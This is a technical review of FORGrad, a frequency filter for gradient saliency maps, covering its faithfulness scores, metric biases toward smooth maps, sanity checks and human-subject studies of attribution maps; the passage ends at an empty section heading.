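The comparison with black-box methods changes more. With noise, HSIC scores 0.36, RISE 0.34, and Sobol and Grad-CAM++ 0.33. The best filtered white-box method, guided backpropagation, scores 0.32. VarGrad and SquareGrad rivalled the black-box methods on the main test, but here their unfiltered scores drop from 0.36 to 0.16 and 0.17, and filtering raises them only to 0.20. Filtered white-box maps may still score well for the time they take, but none of them matches HSIC, Sobol or RISE on this test.

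Without filtering, the score for Integrated Gradients also drops sharply, from 0.24 to 0.06. The method gives low attributions to pixels close to its baseline, which is often zero. Overwriting those pixels with zeros hardly changes the image, which matches their low attributions, but overwriting them with noise does change it. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Gradient×Input also gives low attributions to pixels near zero, and its score drops only from 0.20 to 0.15.

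### The Bayesian analysis

Muzellec and colleagues ran a Bayesian analysis of variance to test whether the improvement was more than chance, treating filtering and the attribution method as fixed factors and the network as a random factor. The analysis gives a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if filtering makes a difference divided by their probability if it makes none.

The Bayes factor was 11.33 for insertion and 1.79 for deletion. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, these factors give probabilities of 92% and 64% that filtering makes a difference. Muzellec and colleagues use a scale on which a factor above 5 is substantial evidence and one above 10 is strong. They call the deletion result moderate, but 1.79 is well short of substantial. This kind of Bayes factor also doesn't show whether filtering made scores better or worse. Deletion scores mostly got worse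 in the noise test, so the 1.79 might be slight evidence that filtering harms them.

Muzellec and colleagues mention that their analysis had few samples. If it used average scores for seven methods on three networks, before and after filtering, it had 42 numbers for each metric. These numbers are not independent, because SmoothGrad, SquareGrad and VarGrad all start from the same kind of noisy gradients, and guided backpropagation duplicates the plain gradient on two of the networks. The evidence for an effect on insertion is good, but perhaps weaker than 11.33 suggests.

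### The combined ranking

Muzellec and colleagues also rank the methods by a single number,

F + μF − stability,

and report that filtered white-box methods now dominate the top five. On ResNet50, these are the rankings, recalculated from the individual scores:

| Rank | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | VarGrad (0.82) | SquareGrad (0.82) |
| 2 | SquareGrad (0.81) | VarGrad (0.79) |
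| 3 | Guided backpropagation (0.48) | SmoothGrad (0.60) |
| 4 | SmoothGrad (0.46) | Guided backpropagation (0.58) |
| 5 | Grad-CAM++ (0.42) | Grad-CAM++ (0.42) |

The paper reports 0.82 for filtered VarGrad, but the component scores add up to 0.79. It also ranks Grad-CAM fifth after filtering, with 0.42. Grad-CAM's component scores add up to 0.40 and those of Grad-CAM++ to 0.42, so the fifth-place entry is probably a misprint for Grad-CAM++.

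The same five methods are in the top five before and after filtering, and four of them are white-box. FORGrad considerably raised the totals of SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, but white-box methods were already at the top of this ranking without it.

A bigger problem is that the sum adds three quantities that aren't comparable. Shrinking every score in a map by the same factor doesn't change F, which is a difference between average probabilities, or μFidelity, which is a correlation. But it does shrink the stability score, unless the maps are put on a common scale. For example, unfiltered Saliency on ResNet50 has a total of 0.18 + 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.09. Dividing every score in its maps by 100 would leave the heatmaps looking the same but raise the total to 0.18 + 0.40 − 0.0067 = 0.57, enough for third place in the ranking before filtering.

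On ConvNeXt, where the ranking does change a lot, the stability term decides the result:

| Method on ConvNeXt | F | μF | Stability | F + μF − stability | F + μF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, filtered | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.00003 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation, filtered | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.00003 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Sobol | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| HSIC | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
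| RISE | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Filtered Saliency ranks first even though all three black-box methods beat it on both F and μFidelity. Its stability score is about 5,000 times smaller than Sobol's, a difference so large that it very likely reflects the size of ConvNeXt's gradients. A simple fix would be to put every map on the same scale before measuring stability. Readers would still have to decide, based on their needs, how much F to give up for more stability.

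### Independent uses of FORGrad

No independent group appears to have published a full repeat of this evaluation, with a cut-off tuned for each network and method. The closest is *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), which added FORGrad to three gradient methods and scored them on 1,000 ImageNet images. One of them, Grad-SHAP, is related to Integrated Gradients and samples random points between baselines and the image.

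They report small gains and label the results as ResNet50. However, the unfiltered scores in that comparison are identical to the averages over four networks (ResNet50, ConvNeXt, VGG16 and a ViT) elsewhere in the paper. The separate ResNet50 scores are higher:

| Method | Unfiltered, as printed | Unfiltered, ResNet50 | With FORGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.294 | 0.396 | 0.308 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 | 0.397 | 0.407 |
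| Grad-SHAP | 0.343 | 0.389 | 0.354 |

If the filtered scores are also averages over four networks, FORGrad improved the scores of all three methods by 0.011 to 0.033. If they are for ResNet50, as labeled, FORGrad worsened the scores of Saliency by 0.088 and Grad-SHAP by 0.035, and improved that of Integrated Gradients by only 0.010. The results can't count as a replication until it is clear which networks the filtered scores cover.

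It's also unclear which version of the filter they tested, since their description gives no cut-off. Xplique's version, for example, filters finished maps instead of gradients, so "FORGrad" may refer to different procedures in different papers.

The unfiltered scores of Møller and colleagues are still useful for checking the claim that black-box methods are more faithful. RISE clearly beat Integrated Gradients on ResNet50 (0.568 against 0.397) and VGG16, but lost to it on ConvNeXt (0.253 against 0.332) and the ViT (0.336 against 0.456). For these scores, insertion started from a blurred image and deletion replaced pixels with zeros. In another test on ConvNeXt, Møller and colleagues varied the replacement pixels, apparently using the same type for both insertion and deletion. RISE then beat Integrated Gradients with noise, zeros and blur. So even on a single network, which of the two methods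 scores higher depends on how the test fills in missing pixels.

Ra-NEM trains a second network to rank pixels so as to optimize the insertion and deletion scores. In the paper that introduced it, Ra-NEM reached an F of 0.607 on ResNet50 after about 12 minutes of training, and then produced maps faster than Saliency. On VGG16 it scored only 0.395, against 0.532 for RISE. It is a serious competitor to FORGrad for someone who only wants a high F with little computation. However, a map trained to score well on F may not explain the network better, and the same concern applies, to a lesser degree, to a cut-off chosen to raise F.

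Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) discuss FORGrad as the closest earlier work in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*. Their own method, FAMPE, changes the frequencies of the picture instead of those of the gradient. It moves the picture step by step towards a different prediction. At each step it makes several noisy copies, with a weight of α on the low frequencies and 1 − α on the high ones, and averages their gradients. Insertion scores differed by 19–36% between the best and worst values of α. On two of the five networks, the best value favoured the high frequencies.

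That doesn't directly contradict FORGrad, because the gradient for an image of mostly fine detail can be smooth or grainy. But it is evidence against assuming that low frequencies are the informative ones for every network. Yavari and colleagues also chose α separately for each image, using a shortened insertion test, and this raised insertion scores on all five networks. However, maps with higher insertion scores did not reliably fall on the labelled object. They recommend checking any method tuned on insertion with an independent measure. FORGrad needs the same check because its cut-off search maximises F.

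## Checking that the scores do not simply reward smooth maps

Filtering raised F for most white-box methods, mainly through insertion. We would expect this if filtering made the maps more faithful, but also if the score favoured smooth maps regardless of what the network does.

### Tuning the filter on the score that judges it

Muzellec and colleagues tuned the cut-off σ on F and then reported F for different images. This guards against choosing a cut-off that scored well by chance, but not against a bias in the metric, because such a bias affects every set of images.

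Suppose that F is the sum of a map's real faithfulness and a bonus for smoothness, with these made-up values:

| σ | Faithfulness | Smoothness bonus | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The search selects σ = 10, and the score of 0.29 holds on new images, even though the map has become less faithful. In practice we can observe only the last column, so a curve of F that rises to a peak and then falls fits both explanations.

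Muzellec and colleagues suggest that black-box methods may score well because their objectives resemble the metrics. Occlusion works much like deletion. Tuning σ on F gives FORGrad a similar advantage. μFidelity, which the search did not use, barely changed on ResNet50 and the ViT.

Some results suggest that the scores do not give every smooth map a large bonus. Filtering did not improve the scores of VarGrad and SquareGrad on ResNet50 when zeros replaced the missing pixels. A general bonus should have raised those scores, unless filtering also made the maps less faithful. However, both methods gained from filtering when noise replaced the missing pixels, so this evidence is weak.

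*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) takes tuning to its limit by optimising the insertion curve directly, then examines the network's hidden computation. A high insertion score shows that the restored pixels are enough to produce the class in that sequence of partly restored images, but the network may compute its answer differently on the whole image.

### Why insertion might favour connected patches

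When the insertion test has restored only part of a dog, a network can probably recognise the dog more easily from a connected patch than from the same number of scattered pixels. Two maps could therefore assign the dog equal importance and still get different insertion scores.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far these partly restored images are from the training data by comparing the network's internal features for each image with those of its nearest neighbour in that data. Across 11 ways of replacing missing pixels, about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly close to it. Thomas Fel co-wrote both this paper and FORGrad.

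They conclude that insertion gives higher scores to maps that return the image to something normal in the fewest steps. They did not test smoothness, but restoring a connected piece of the object is a plausible way to make the image normal again quickly.

They also found that changing the replacement altered the insertion ranking of methods much less than the deletion ranking. This stability is weak support for the insertion ranking if it comes from how the network handles strange images. But deletion isn't a safe alternative, because its ranking depends on the replacement even for a linear model. Picard and colleagues prove that Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and Occlusion give the best deletion score when zeros replace the pixels. When the test adds uniform noise instead, Saliency and SmoothGrad are best.

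Related evidence comes from segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) reports that insertion tends to favour broader maps and advises against ranking methods by insertion alone.

### Random blobs and scattered pixels

Muzellec and colleagues tested for a smoothness bias with maps that contain no information about the network. They drew a Gaussian blob at a random position in an empty map, then made a grainy counterpart by scattering the blob's pixels over the image. These are the average scores for 1,000 maps of each kind, with Saliency for comparison:

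| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | F | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.316 | 0.127 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random blob | 0.187 | 0.205 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Same pixels, scattered | 0.179 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.310 |

They conclude that F has no apparent bias towards smooth maps and that μFidelity favours grainy ones. The control rules out the simplest concern, that any smooth map gets a high F. The scattered maps scored 0.059 higher than the blobs. That difference comes from deletion, since the blobs did very slightly better on insertion.

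The control doesn't rule out a bonus for smooth maps that are already in the right place. A random blob often misses the object, so deleting the blob first leaves the object intact, while scattered pixels nearly always damage some of it. Suppose that a blob scores 0.1 more than scattered pixels when it lands on the object and 0.05 less when it doesn't. If it lands on the object a fifth of the time, the average difference is

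0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.05 = −0.02,

which looks like no bias towards smoothness. But a gradient map is usually centred roughly on the object already, so filtering it could earn most of the 0.1.

The scattered maps reached a μFidelity score of 0.310, but a map unrelated to the network should have an average correlation of about zero if every random set of pixels has the same size. The number of removed pixels may have varied, which could explain the difference. Removing more pixels usually lowers the output further, and when a map's scores are evenly scattered, it also removes more of the map's total. The two quantities then rise together even though the map is unrelated to the network. The effect is weaker for a blob map, because the amount removed from its total depends mostly on whether the removed pixels include the blob.

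If this explanation is right, the test favors grainy maps because of how it samples pixels, and keeping the sets the same size would remove the bias. Either way, the scattered maps' score of 0.31 is a better baseline than zero for μFidelity on ResNet50. RISE scores 0.34, only 0.03 higher.

### Stronger controls

A blob in the centre of the image would be a harder control to beat. Photographers tend to centre their subject, so the blob would often cover the object even though it doesn't depend on the network. *READ* (2026), which evaluates attribution maps for video, includes a centre map and a random map among its controls. It also measures how contiguous each method's maps are, which makes it easier to see whether the scores simply follow contiguity.

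An even better control is a map from a network with random weights, filtered in the same way and scored on the trained network. Such a map can still follow the edges and textures of the image, so after filtering it would highlight the busiest regions, which often include the object.

Each control should have its own search for σ, because otherwise only FORGrad benefits from tuning. The useful comparison is then between the gains from filtering. For example, if filtering raised F from 0.18 to 0.28 for the trained network's Saliency map and from 0.05 to 0.12 for the random network's map, smoothness alone could account for 0.07 of the 0.10 gain. Neither control requires training a network, and Muzellec and colleagues do not report either.

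### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks on whether a map depends on what the network has learned. As Sarpong and Commey describe them, one replaces the network's weights with random values, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. The map should change substantially in both cases. Otherwise, the method may be doing little more than edge detection, which can produce a sensible-looking map of any picture without using the network.

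The weight check usually randomises one layer after another from the output towards the input, as Sixt and colleagues did. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) measures how much the map changes after each step by its rank correlation with the original.

Muzellec and colleagues ran the weight check on filtered maps from ResNet50 and compared the heatmaps by eye. Adding FORGrad didn't change which methods passed and which failed. This is good evidence that the filter doesn't reduce every map to the same central patch, but it doesn't explain why F rose.

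A method can also have a high F and still fail the check. Guided backpropagation is the best-known method that fails it, and its unfiltered F on ResNet50 is well above Saliency's.

The checkerboard from downsampling appears in both trained and untrained networks, so removing it might make their maps less alike. Measuring the correlations would have shown whether it does, and a drop would directly support FORGrad's claim that it removes an artifact of the architecture.

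The measurement would need a reference value, because unrelated smooth maps resemble each other by chance more than unrelated grainy ones do. A cut-off of 10 leaves 441 waves. If they are equally strong, the chance correlation between two unrelated maps is typically about 1/√441 ≈ 0.05, compared with 0.004 for unfiltered maps. The chance correlation is larger if a few slow waves dominate.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, provides a suitable reference by comparing the maps of five randomised models with one another, with the trained model's map and with the input. If maps from different random models look alike, the input or the architecture must be producing much of the pattern.

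SmoothGrad deserves particular attention because it had the largest gain from filtering on ResNet50. *FedXCrop* (2026), which studies a classifier of crop diseases, ran the weight check on 40 images from apple classes. These are some of the rank correlations with the original map:

| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
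| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and that low-level image structure determines much of its map. Smoothing such a map may place a patch over the busiest part of the picture, which could raise F without revealing more about what the network learned. *FedXCrop* used a small sample and a different network, so the test would be worth repeating on ResNet50 with filtered SmoothGrad maps.

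Passing the test is not enough either, because a method that returned new random noise every time would also pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only to complement others, citing known problems with randomising layers from the output down. It also shows that the result depends heavily on the similarity measure. After it randomised the last three feed-forward layers of a VGG16, the average similarity between the old and new Saliency maps was 0.19, 0.42 and 0.35 on the three measures it used.

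### Localisation on grids of pictures

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested smoothing without removing any pixels. They used GridPG with four pictures in a 2×2 grid, where the score for each class is

L = positive attribution in the right picture / positive attribution in the whole grid.

If a map is the same for every class it is meant to explain, its four scores add up to 1 and average exactly 0.25. This holds for any such map, including a centred blob or the output of an edge detector, so smoothness alone can't raise the average.

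Smoothing can still raise L by cancelling scores of opposite sign. Suppose the right picture has the scores 3, −1, 3 and −1, and each of the other three has 2, −2, 2 and −2. The positive scores add up to 6 in the right picture and 12 in the other three combined, so L = 6/18 ≈ 0.33. Averaging within each picture changes every score to 1 in the right picture and 0 in the others, which raises L to 1.

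Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 attributions per method for the convolutional networks VGG11 and ResNet18, using pictures that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. They blurred the finished Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input maps with Gaussian kernels up to 257 pixels wide, on a grid 448 pixels wide.

On VGG11, both methods improved as the kernel got wider. With the widest kernel, Integrated Gradients beat Grad-CAM, even though Grad-CAM explained only the last part of the network. Blurring also made it more likely that pictures that were easy to localise with one method were easy with the other. The rank correlation between their localisation scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80 with a kernel 129 pixels wide, then fell to 0.71 with the widest.

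Rao and colleagues suspected that blurring didn't help Gradient×Input on ResNet18 because that network, unlike their VGG11, has batch normalisation. Batch normalisation centres the inputs to the next layer around zero, which makes the signs of their contributions nearly arbitrary. When they tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation, blurring didn't help Gradient×Input there either.

ResNet50V2 also has batch normalisation, so the result is a reason not to assume that smoothing helps every method on that network. The result may not apply directly to FORGrad, which filters the gradient before multiplying it by the image.

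These results are probably the best evidence that smoothing can bring out information about the class, although the scale is coarse. The widest kernel has a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, on images 224 pixels wide.

GridPG also assumes that the network doesn't use evidence from the other pictures, which can fail when two pictures show different breeds of dog. DiFull avoids this problem by giving each picture its own classification head, with no connection to the other pictures, so any attribution outside the right picture must be wrong. Gradient methods score almost perfectly on DiFull because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero.

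RISE did poorly on both tests, although it had the highest F on ResNet50 in Muzellec and colleagues' evaluation. Its random masks give credit to irrelevant pixels that happen to share a mask with relevant ones. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 masks, but found similar results with 6,000 in a subset of their experiments. The two evaluations used different networks, so they don't directly contradict each other, but RISE's poor results are still a reason to doubt that the method with the highest F is the most faithful.

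### Removing pixels and retraining

Because ROAR retrains the network on the erased pictures, it avoids the mismatch with the training data. Unfortunately, ROAR, in which a lower accuracy is better, has a strong preference for connected regions. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared erasing random pixels with erasing one random rectangle of the same total area. These are the accuracies of a retrained ResNet50 on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs:

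| Share erased | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

ROAR rates the rectangle as a far better explanation, although neither method uses the network. This is probably because a retrained network can learn to fill scattered gaps from the neighbouring pixels, but not a large missing block. The direction of the bias depends on the design of the test, since scattered pixels did better than blobs in Muzellec and colleagues' deletion test, which involves no retraining.

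Song and colleagues then applied a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel to finished maps from several methods and baselines. Across three datasets and three erasure rates, blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Among the unblurred maps, total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in final accuracy, depending on the dataset and erasure rate. Kim and colleagues' ROAR result for RectGrad may also partly reflect smoothness, because RectGrad's maps had unusually low total variation.

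ROAD, a variant by Rong and colleagues (2022), changes how the test removes pixels so that the shape of the erased area reveals less about the class. It didn't solve this problem. Blurring improved the ROAD result in 78 of the 81 comparisons.

Song and colleagues back up their experiments with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. For a given picture, an operation that uses only the map can't add information about the network. They also construct a case where such an operation improves the ROAR score while destroying that information:

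- A picture has two random binary pixels, and its class is the value of the first.
- The original map ranks one of the two pixels higher, depending on the model. Erasing that pixel removes the class information only half of the time.
- The processed map always ranks the first pixel higher. Erasing it always removes the class information, so the ROAR score improves, but the map is now the same for every model.

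A better score therefore does not prove that a filtered map contains more information about the network. Filtering could still be useful, however. The average of 100 noisy measurements contains less information than the full list, but it can be a much better estimate than any single measurement. If the grain is noise, filtering could work in the same way.

FORGrad filters the signed gradient before Saliency takes absolute values. The filtered map can't contain more information than the signed gradient, but it can contain information that the ordinary Saliency map lacks, because taking absolute values discards the signs.

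### Tasks with known relevant pixels

DiFull identifies pixels that cannot matter, but it doesn't show which of the remaining pixels do. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* therefore calls good localisation on DiFull a necessary but not sufficient condition for a good method.

A synthetic task could supply the missing answer, for example one using generated pictures whose class depends only on a small symbol placed somewhere on a random background. A trained network might still respond to the background, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment with the uninformative patch, so we can't infer what the network uses from the rule for the task. It would be safer to build a simple network by hand, or to block the connections from the background as DiFull does.

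A fair test of a low-pass filter should include relevant patterns of several sizes, such as a broad disc, a patch of fine stripes and a single pixel. The researcher could choose σ by maximising F and then compare the filtered maps with the known answer. If filtering raised F but hid the stripes or moved the peak away from the single pixel, we would know that the metric was at fault. Muzellec and colleagues did not run such a test, though it would require few resources.

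### A checklist for claimed improvements

- **Separate scores:** Report insertion and deletion as well as F. A gain in insertion alone may come from grouping pixels together.
- **Replacement pixels:** Repeat the test with at least two ways of filling in missing pixels.
- **Smooth controls:** Compare the map with a centred blob and with a filtered map from a randomised network, and tune σ for each control.
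- **Smoothness:** Report total variation or expected frequency next to each score, as Song and colleagues recommend for total variation. If the ranking simply follows smoothness, it says little about faithfulness.
- **Weights:** Randomise the network and measure how much the filtered map changes. Use the similarity between maps from different random networks as the reference.
- **An untuned test:** Include a measure that played no part in choosing σ. GridPG is a good choice because maps that ignore the class average 0.25.
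- **Fine detail:** Test at least one case where a small or finely textured pattern is known to matter, and check that it is still visible after filtering.

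## Testing whether people understand the model better

All the tests so far score maps automatically. Sarpong and Commey note that this is usual in the field and that tests with experts doing real tasks remain rare.

### Appearance, human attention and usefulness

People may like a map because it looks clean, because it highlights what they would look at themselves, or because it helps them predict or correct the model. These reasons can conflict. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) studied a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. A map that highlighted the background would help people predict this network, while a clean map centred on the animal's face would match most people's attention but hide the network's mistake.

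*AttributionLab* (2023) describes the risk as confirmation bias, in which we see a map highlight the object, conclude that the network uses the object, and accept the map as correct. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) also warns that judging maps only by eye can mislead.

Muzellec and colleagues report example maps and automatic scores for FORGrad, but no user study. They describe the filtered examples as "more interpretable", which is their own judgement of how the maps look. No later study appears to compare how well people understand the model with filtered and unfiltered maps, so the evidence has to come from tests of other methods.

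### Learning to predict a network's answers

Colin and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment, because it included both Saliency and SmoothGrad. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the network's answer and a map for each, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without maps. Each person saw maps from only one method, and a comparison group saw no maps. Of the 1,150 participants, 723 passed the screening, or about 30 for each method and task.

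In the husky task, the network was wrong on half of the pictures shown, so someone who just named the right animal would score 50%. The same was true of the ImageNet task, which used two species of fox that the network often confused. The third task used leaves from two plant families that can't be told apart by shape.

Utility is a group's average accuracy divided by that of the group without maps:

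| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient×Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Control map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On the husky task, participants averaged 74.0% with SmoothGrad, 65.6% with Saliency and 61.6% without a map. Of the two methods, only SmoothGrad was significantly better than no map, but this doesn't establish that it was better than Saliency. The reported test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points between participants. The 95% interval for the 8.4-point gap between SmoothGrad and Saliency is therefore roughly 1 to 16 points, without correcting for the number of methods compared.

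The two methods tied on the leaves. On the foxes, no method was significantly better than having no map. So the evidence for smoother maps comes mainly from one task, and SmoothGrad isn't a spatial filter.

Colin and colleagues also checked whether faithfulness scores predicted utility. Deletion, insertion and μFidelity all predicted it poorly, and for deletion the relation was, if anything, slightly negative. With six methods and three tasks, the experiment could have missed a moderate relation, but it doesn't support assuming that a gain of 0.10 in F makes a map more useful.

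They suggest that maps fail when the regions that matter look alike in both classes. A map can show that the ears matter without showing what about them matters. Across methods and tasks, utility generally fell as the highlighted regions became more similar. Integrated Gradients was an exception on the leaves, where its maps helped significantly even though the regions they highlighted were more similar than those of any method on the foxes. If this explanation is broadly right, filtering won't help with the foxes, because a cleaner map still shows only which regions matter.

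Thomas Fel and Thomas Serre worked on both this study and FORGrad. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing a method at about $50 per task and released their software, so testing a filtered map the same way would have been cheap.

### Deciding whether a prediction is right

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether 320 lay participants could catch a model's mistakes, which is different from predicting its output. Each participant saw a picture, the label chosen by a ResNet34 and the model's confidence, and had to accept or reject the label. Some also saw an attribution map or the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class.

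These are their average accuracies, in percent, over a mixture of correctly labelled pictures, mislabelled ones, and ones altered to fool the network:

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Salient-object map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

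Extremal Perturbation searches for a smooth region that maximises the network's confidence. The salient-object map comes from a separate network that marks whatever stands out in the picture, so it contains no information about how the ResNet34 classified the picture. On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly.

On unaltered ImageNet pictures, weighted by how common each kind is, the network alone was right 80.8% of the time. People who also saw its confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people with any of the three maps beat the network alone by about 6 to 8 points. One of these was the salient-object map, so a map can help people make better decisions without explaining the network, perhaps just by directing them to the object.

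Nguyen and colleagues found that people's accuracy correlated poorly with automatic scores of whether a map overlapped a box that a person had drawn around the object. This is evidence against using resemblance to human judgement as a stand-in for usefulness, but it doesn't directly test F or μFidelity. After a pilot, the researchers also dropped the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients because the maps were too noisy to be useful. That noise is a good reason to want a filter, but without those methods, the main study provides no evidence of how a filtered gradient map would compare with a raw one.

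*HIVE* (2021) tested Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations made people trust predictions, including wrong ones, but were too similar for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The study measured people's decisions rather than faithfulness scores, and its results show why trust is a poor substitute for either measure.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague ideas, and such ratings tend to be unreliable. The objection is about explanations built from example parts of pictures, but it would apply equally to asking people how "clear" a filtered map is.

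### Changing only how correct the map is

Maps from different attribution methods differ in colour, detail and spread as well as in faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by constructing the maps themselves. They showed 200 people curves with a highlighted section and asked them to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The class depended on whether one short section contained a peak or a valley, and other bumps in the curve made that section hard to find without help.

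They then shifted the highlight so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right section. Its general appearance stayed the same. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted 20 more without it:

| Overlap with the right section | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points |

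Guessing would give 50%. The falls from 100% to 70% and from 85% to 70% were significant, but the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues ruled out a loss of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%, where most people were already close to guessing.

This is the best evidence that correctness can matter to people, though it also suggests that small improvements may not. We can't use it to estimate how much a given change in F matters, because overlap with a known section is a different measure and people in this task had no intuition about the answer to fall back on. That lack of intuition may explain why correctness mattered here when faithfulness scores failed to predict usefulness for photographs. Baer and colleagues also describe a study by Kares and colleagues of three kinds of saliency map on ImageNet, in which the best kind depended on whether the maps were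 judged by automatic scores, people's ratings or people's performance.

Even with perfect highlights, only 14 of 51 participants could name the pattern the AI used. Some participants predicted the AI's decisions well but described the wrong rule. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only in the group given fully correct explanations, so asking people whether they understood would have been a poor way to detect misleading maps.

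### How smoothing could help

*Saliency Cards* (2022), a scheme for documenting saliency methods, makes the usual argument for cleaner maps, which is that maps with too many highlighted features take a long time to interpret and noise can obscure the signal. The husky task supports this. Colin and colleagues argue that the Saliency method broke the large background area into small, scattered patches, which made it hard to see that the background as a whole mattered. They also used compression as a rough measure of how complicated each map was. On one task, people learned more from the simpler maps, but the relation was weak overall.

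More recent evidence comes from Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. They put a Gaussian low-pass filter inside a network, after its first block of layers, and trained it adversarially. Then 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps from this network, from an adversarially trained network without the filter, and from an ordinary one. The scale ran from 1 to 5:

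| Network | Explanation is sufficient | Trust in the classification | Judged easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarially trained, with filter | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the filter. It raised the sufficiency rating by 0.34 but the trust rating by only 0.06, and more than twice as many people preferred the filtered maps. These results are all opinions about the maps, and no one had to predict what a network would do. Each map also came from a different network.

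### How smoothing could hurt

A cleaner map could make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the study by Bhusal and colleagues, participants rated their trust in the filtered network more than a point higher than in the ordinary one, although its accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures was lower (80.8%, compared with 90.9%). Most of the increase in trust came from adversarial training rather than the filter, and the adversarially trained networks were much more resistant to deliberate attacks, so some of the extra trust may be deserved. But participants were judging from the maps, which didn't show them how accurate the networks were on either normal or attacked pictures.

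*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) measured the gap between confidence and accuracy more directly. In its experiment, 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This shows that saliency maps can create unwarranted confidence, but the experiment didn't compare smooth maps with grainy ones, so it doesn't show that filtering makes the problem worse.

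Filtering could also hide small features that decide the answer. On an X-ray 224 pixels wide, for example, a cut-off of 10 would spread the score of a three-pixel spot over its surroundings. A doctor could no longer tell from the map whether the network had used the spot or the tissue around it.

The leaves provide some evidence for this concern. The network relied on veins and leaf edges, and Colin and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM and Occlusion were too coarse to pick them out. Saliency tied for last among the six methods on the huskies but tied for first on the leaves. But its lead over Grad-CAM on the leaves was only about two points, which could easily be chance. Participants with Grad-CAM also finished fastest, which doesn't fit well with the suggestion that people took longer to learn from coarse maps.

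Extremal Perturbation, which smooths its regions heavily, significantly reduced people's accuracy on dog breeds. Showing people similar, unblurred pictures reduced accuracy about as much, so lost detail may not be the reason.

Nobody seems to have published a user study of low-pass filtered gradient maps for medical images. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with saliency maps, describes one study in which maps improved diagnostic accuracy when shown with the AI's predictions and scores, but not when shown alone. The effect of a map may therefore depend on what is shown with it, so a trial of filtering in medicine should show doctors everything they would normally see.

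### A study that would answer the question

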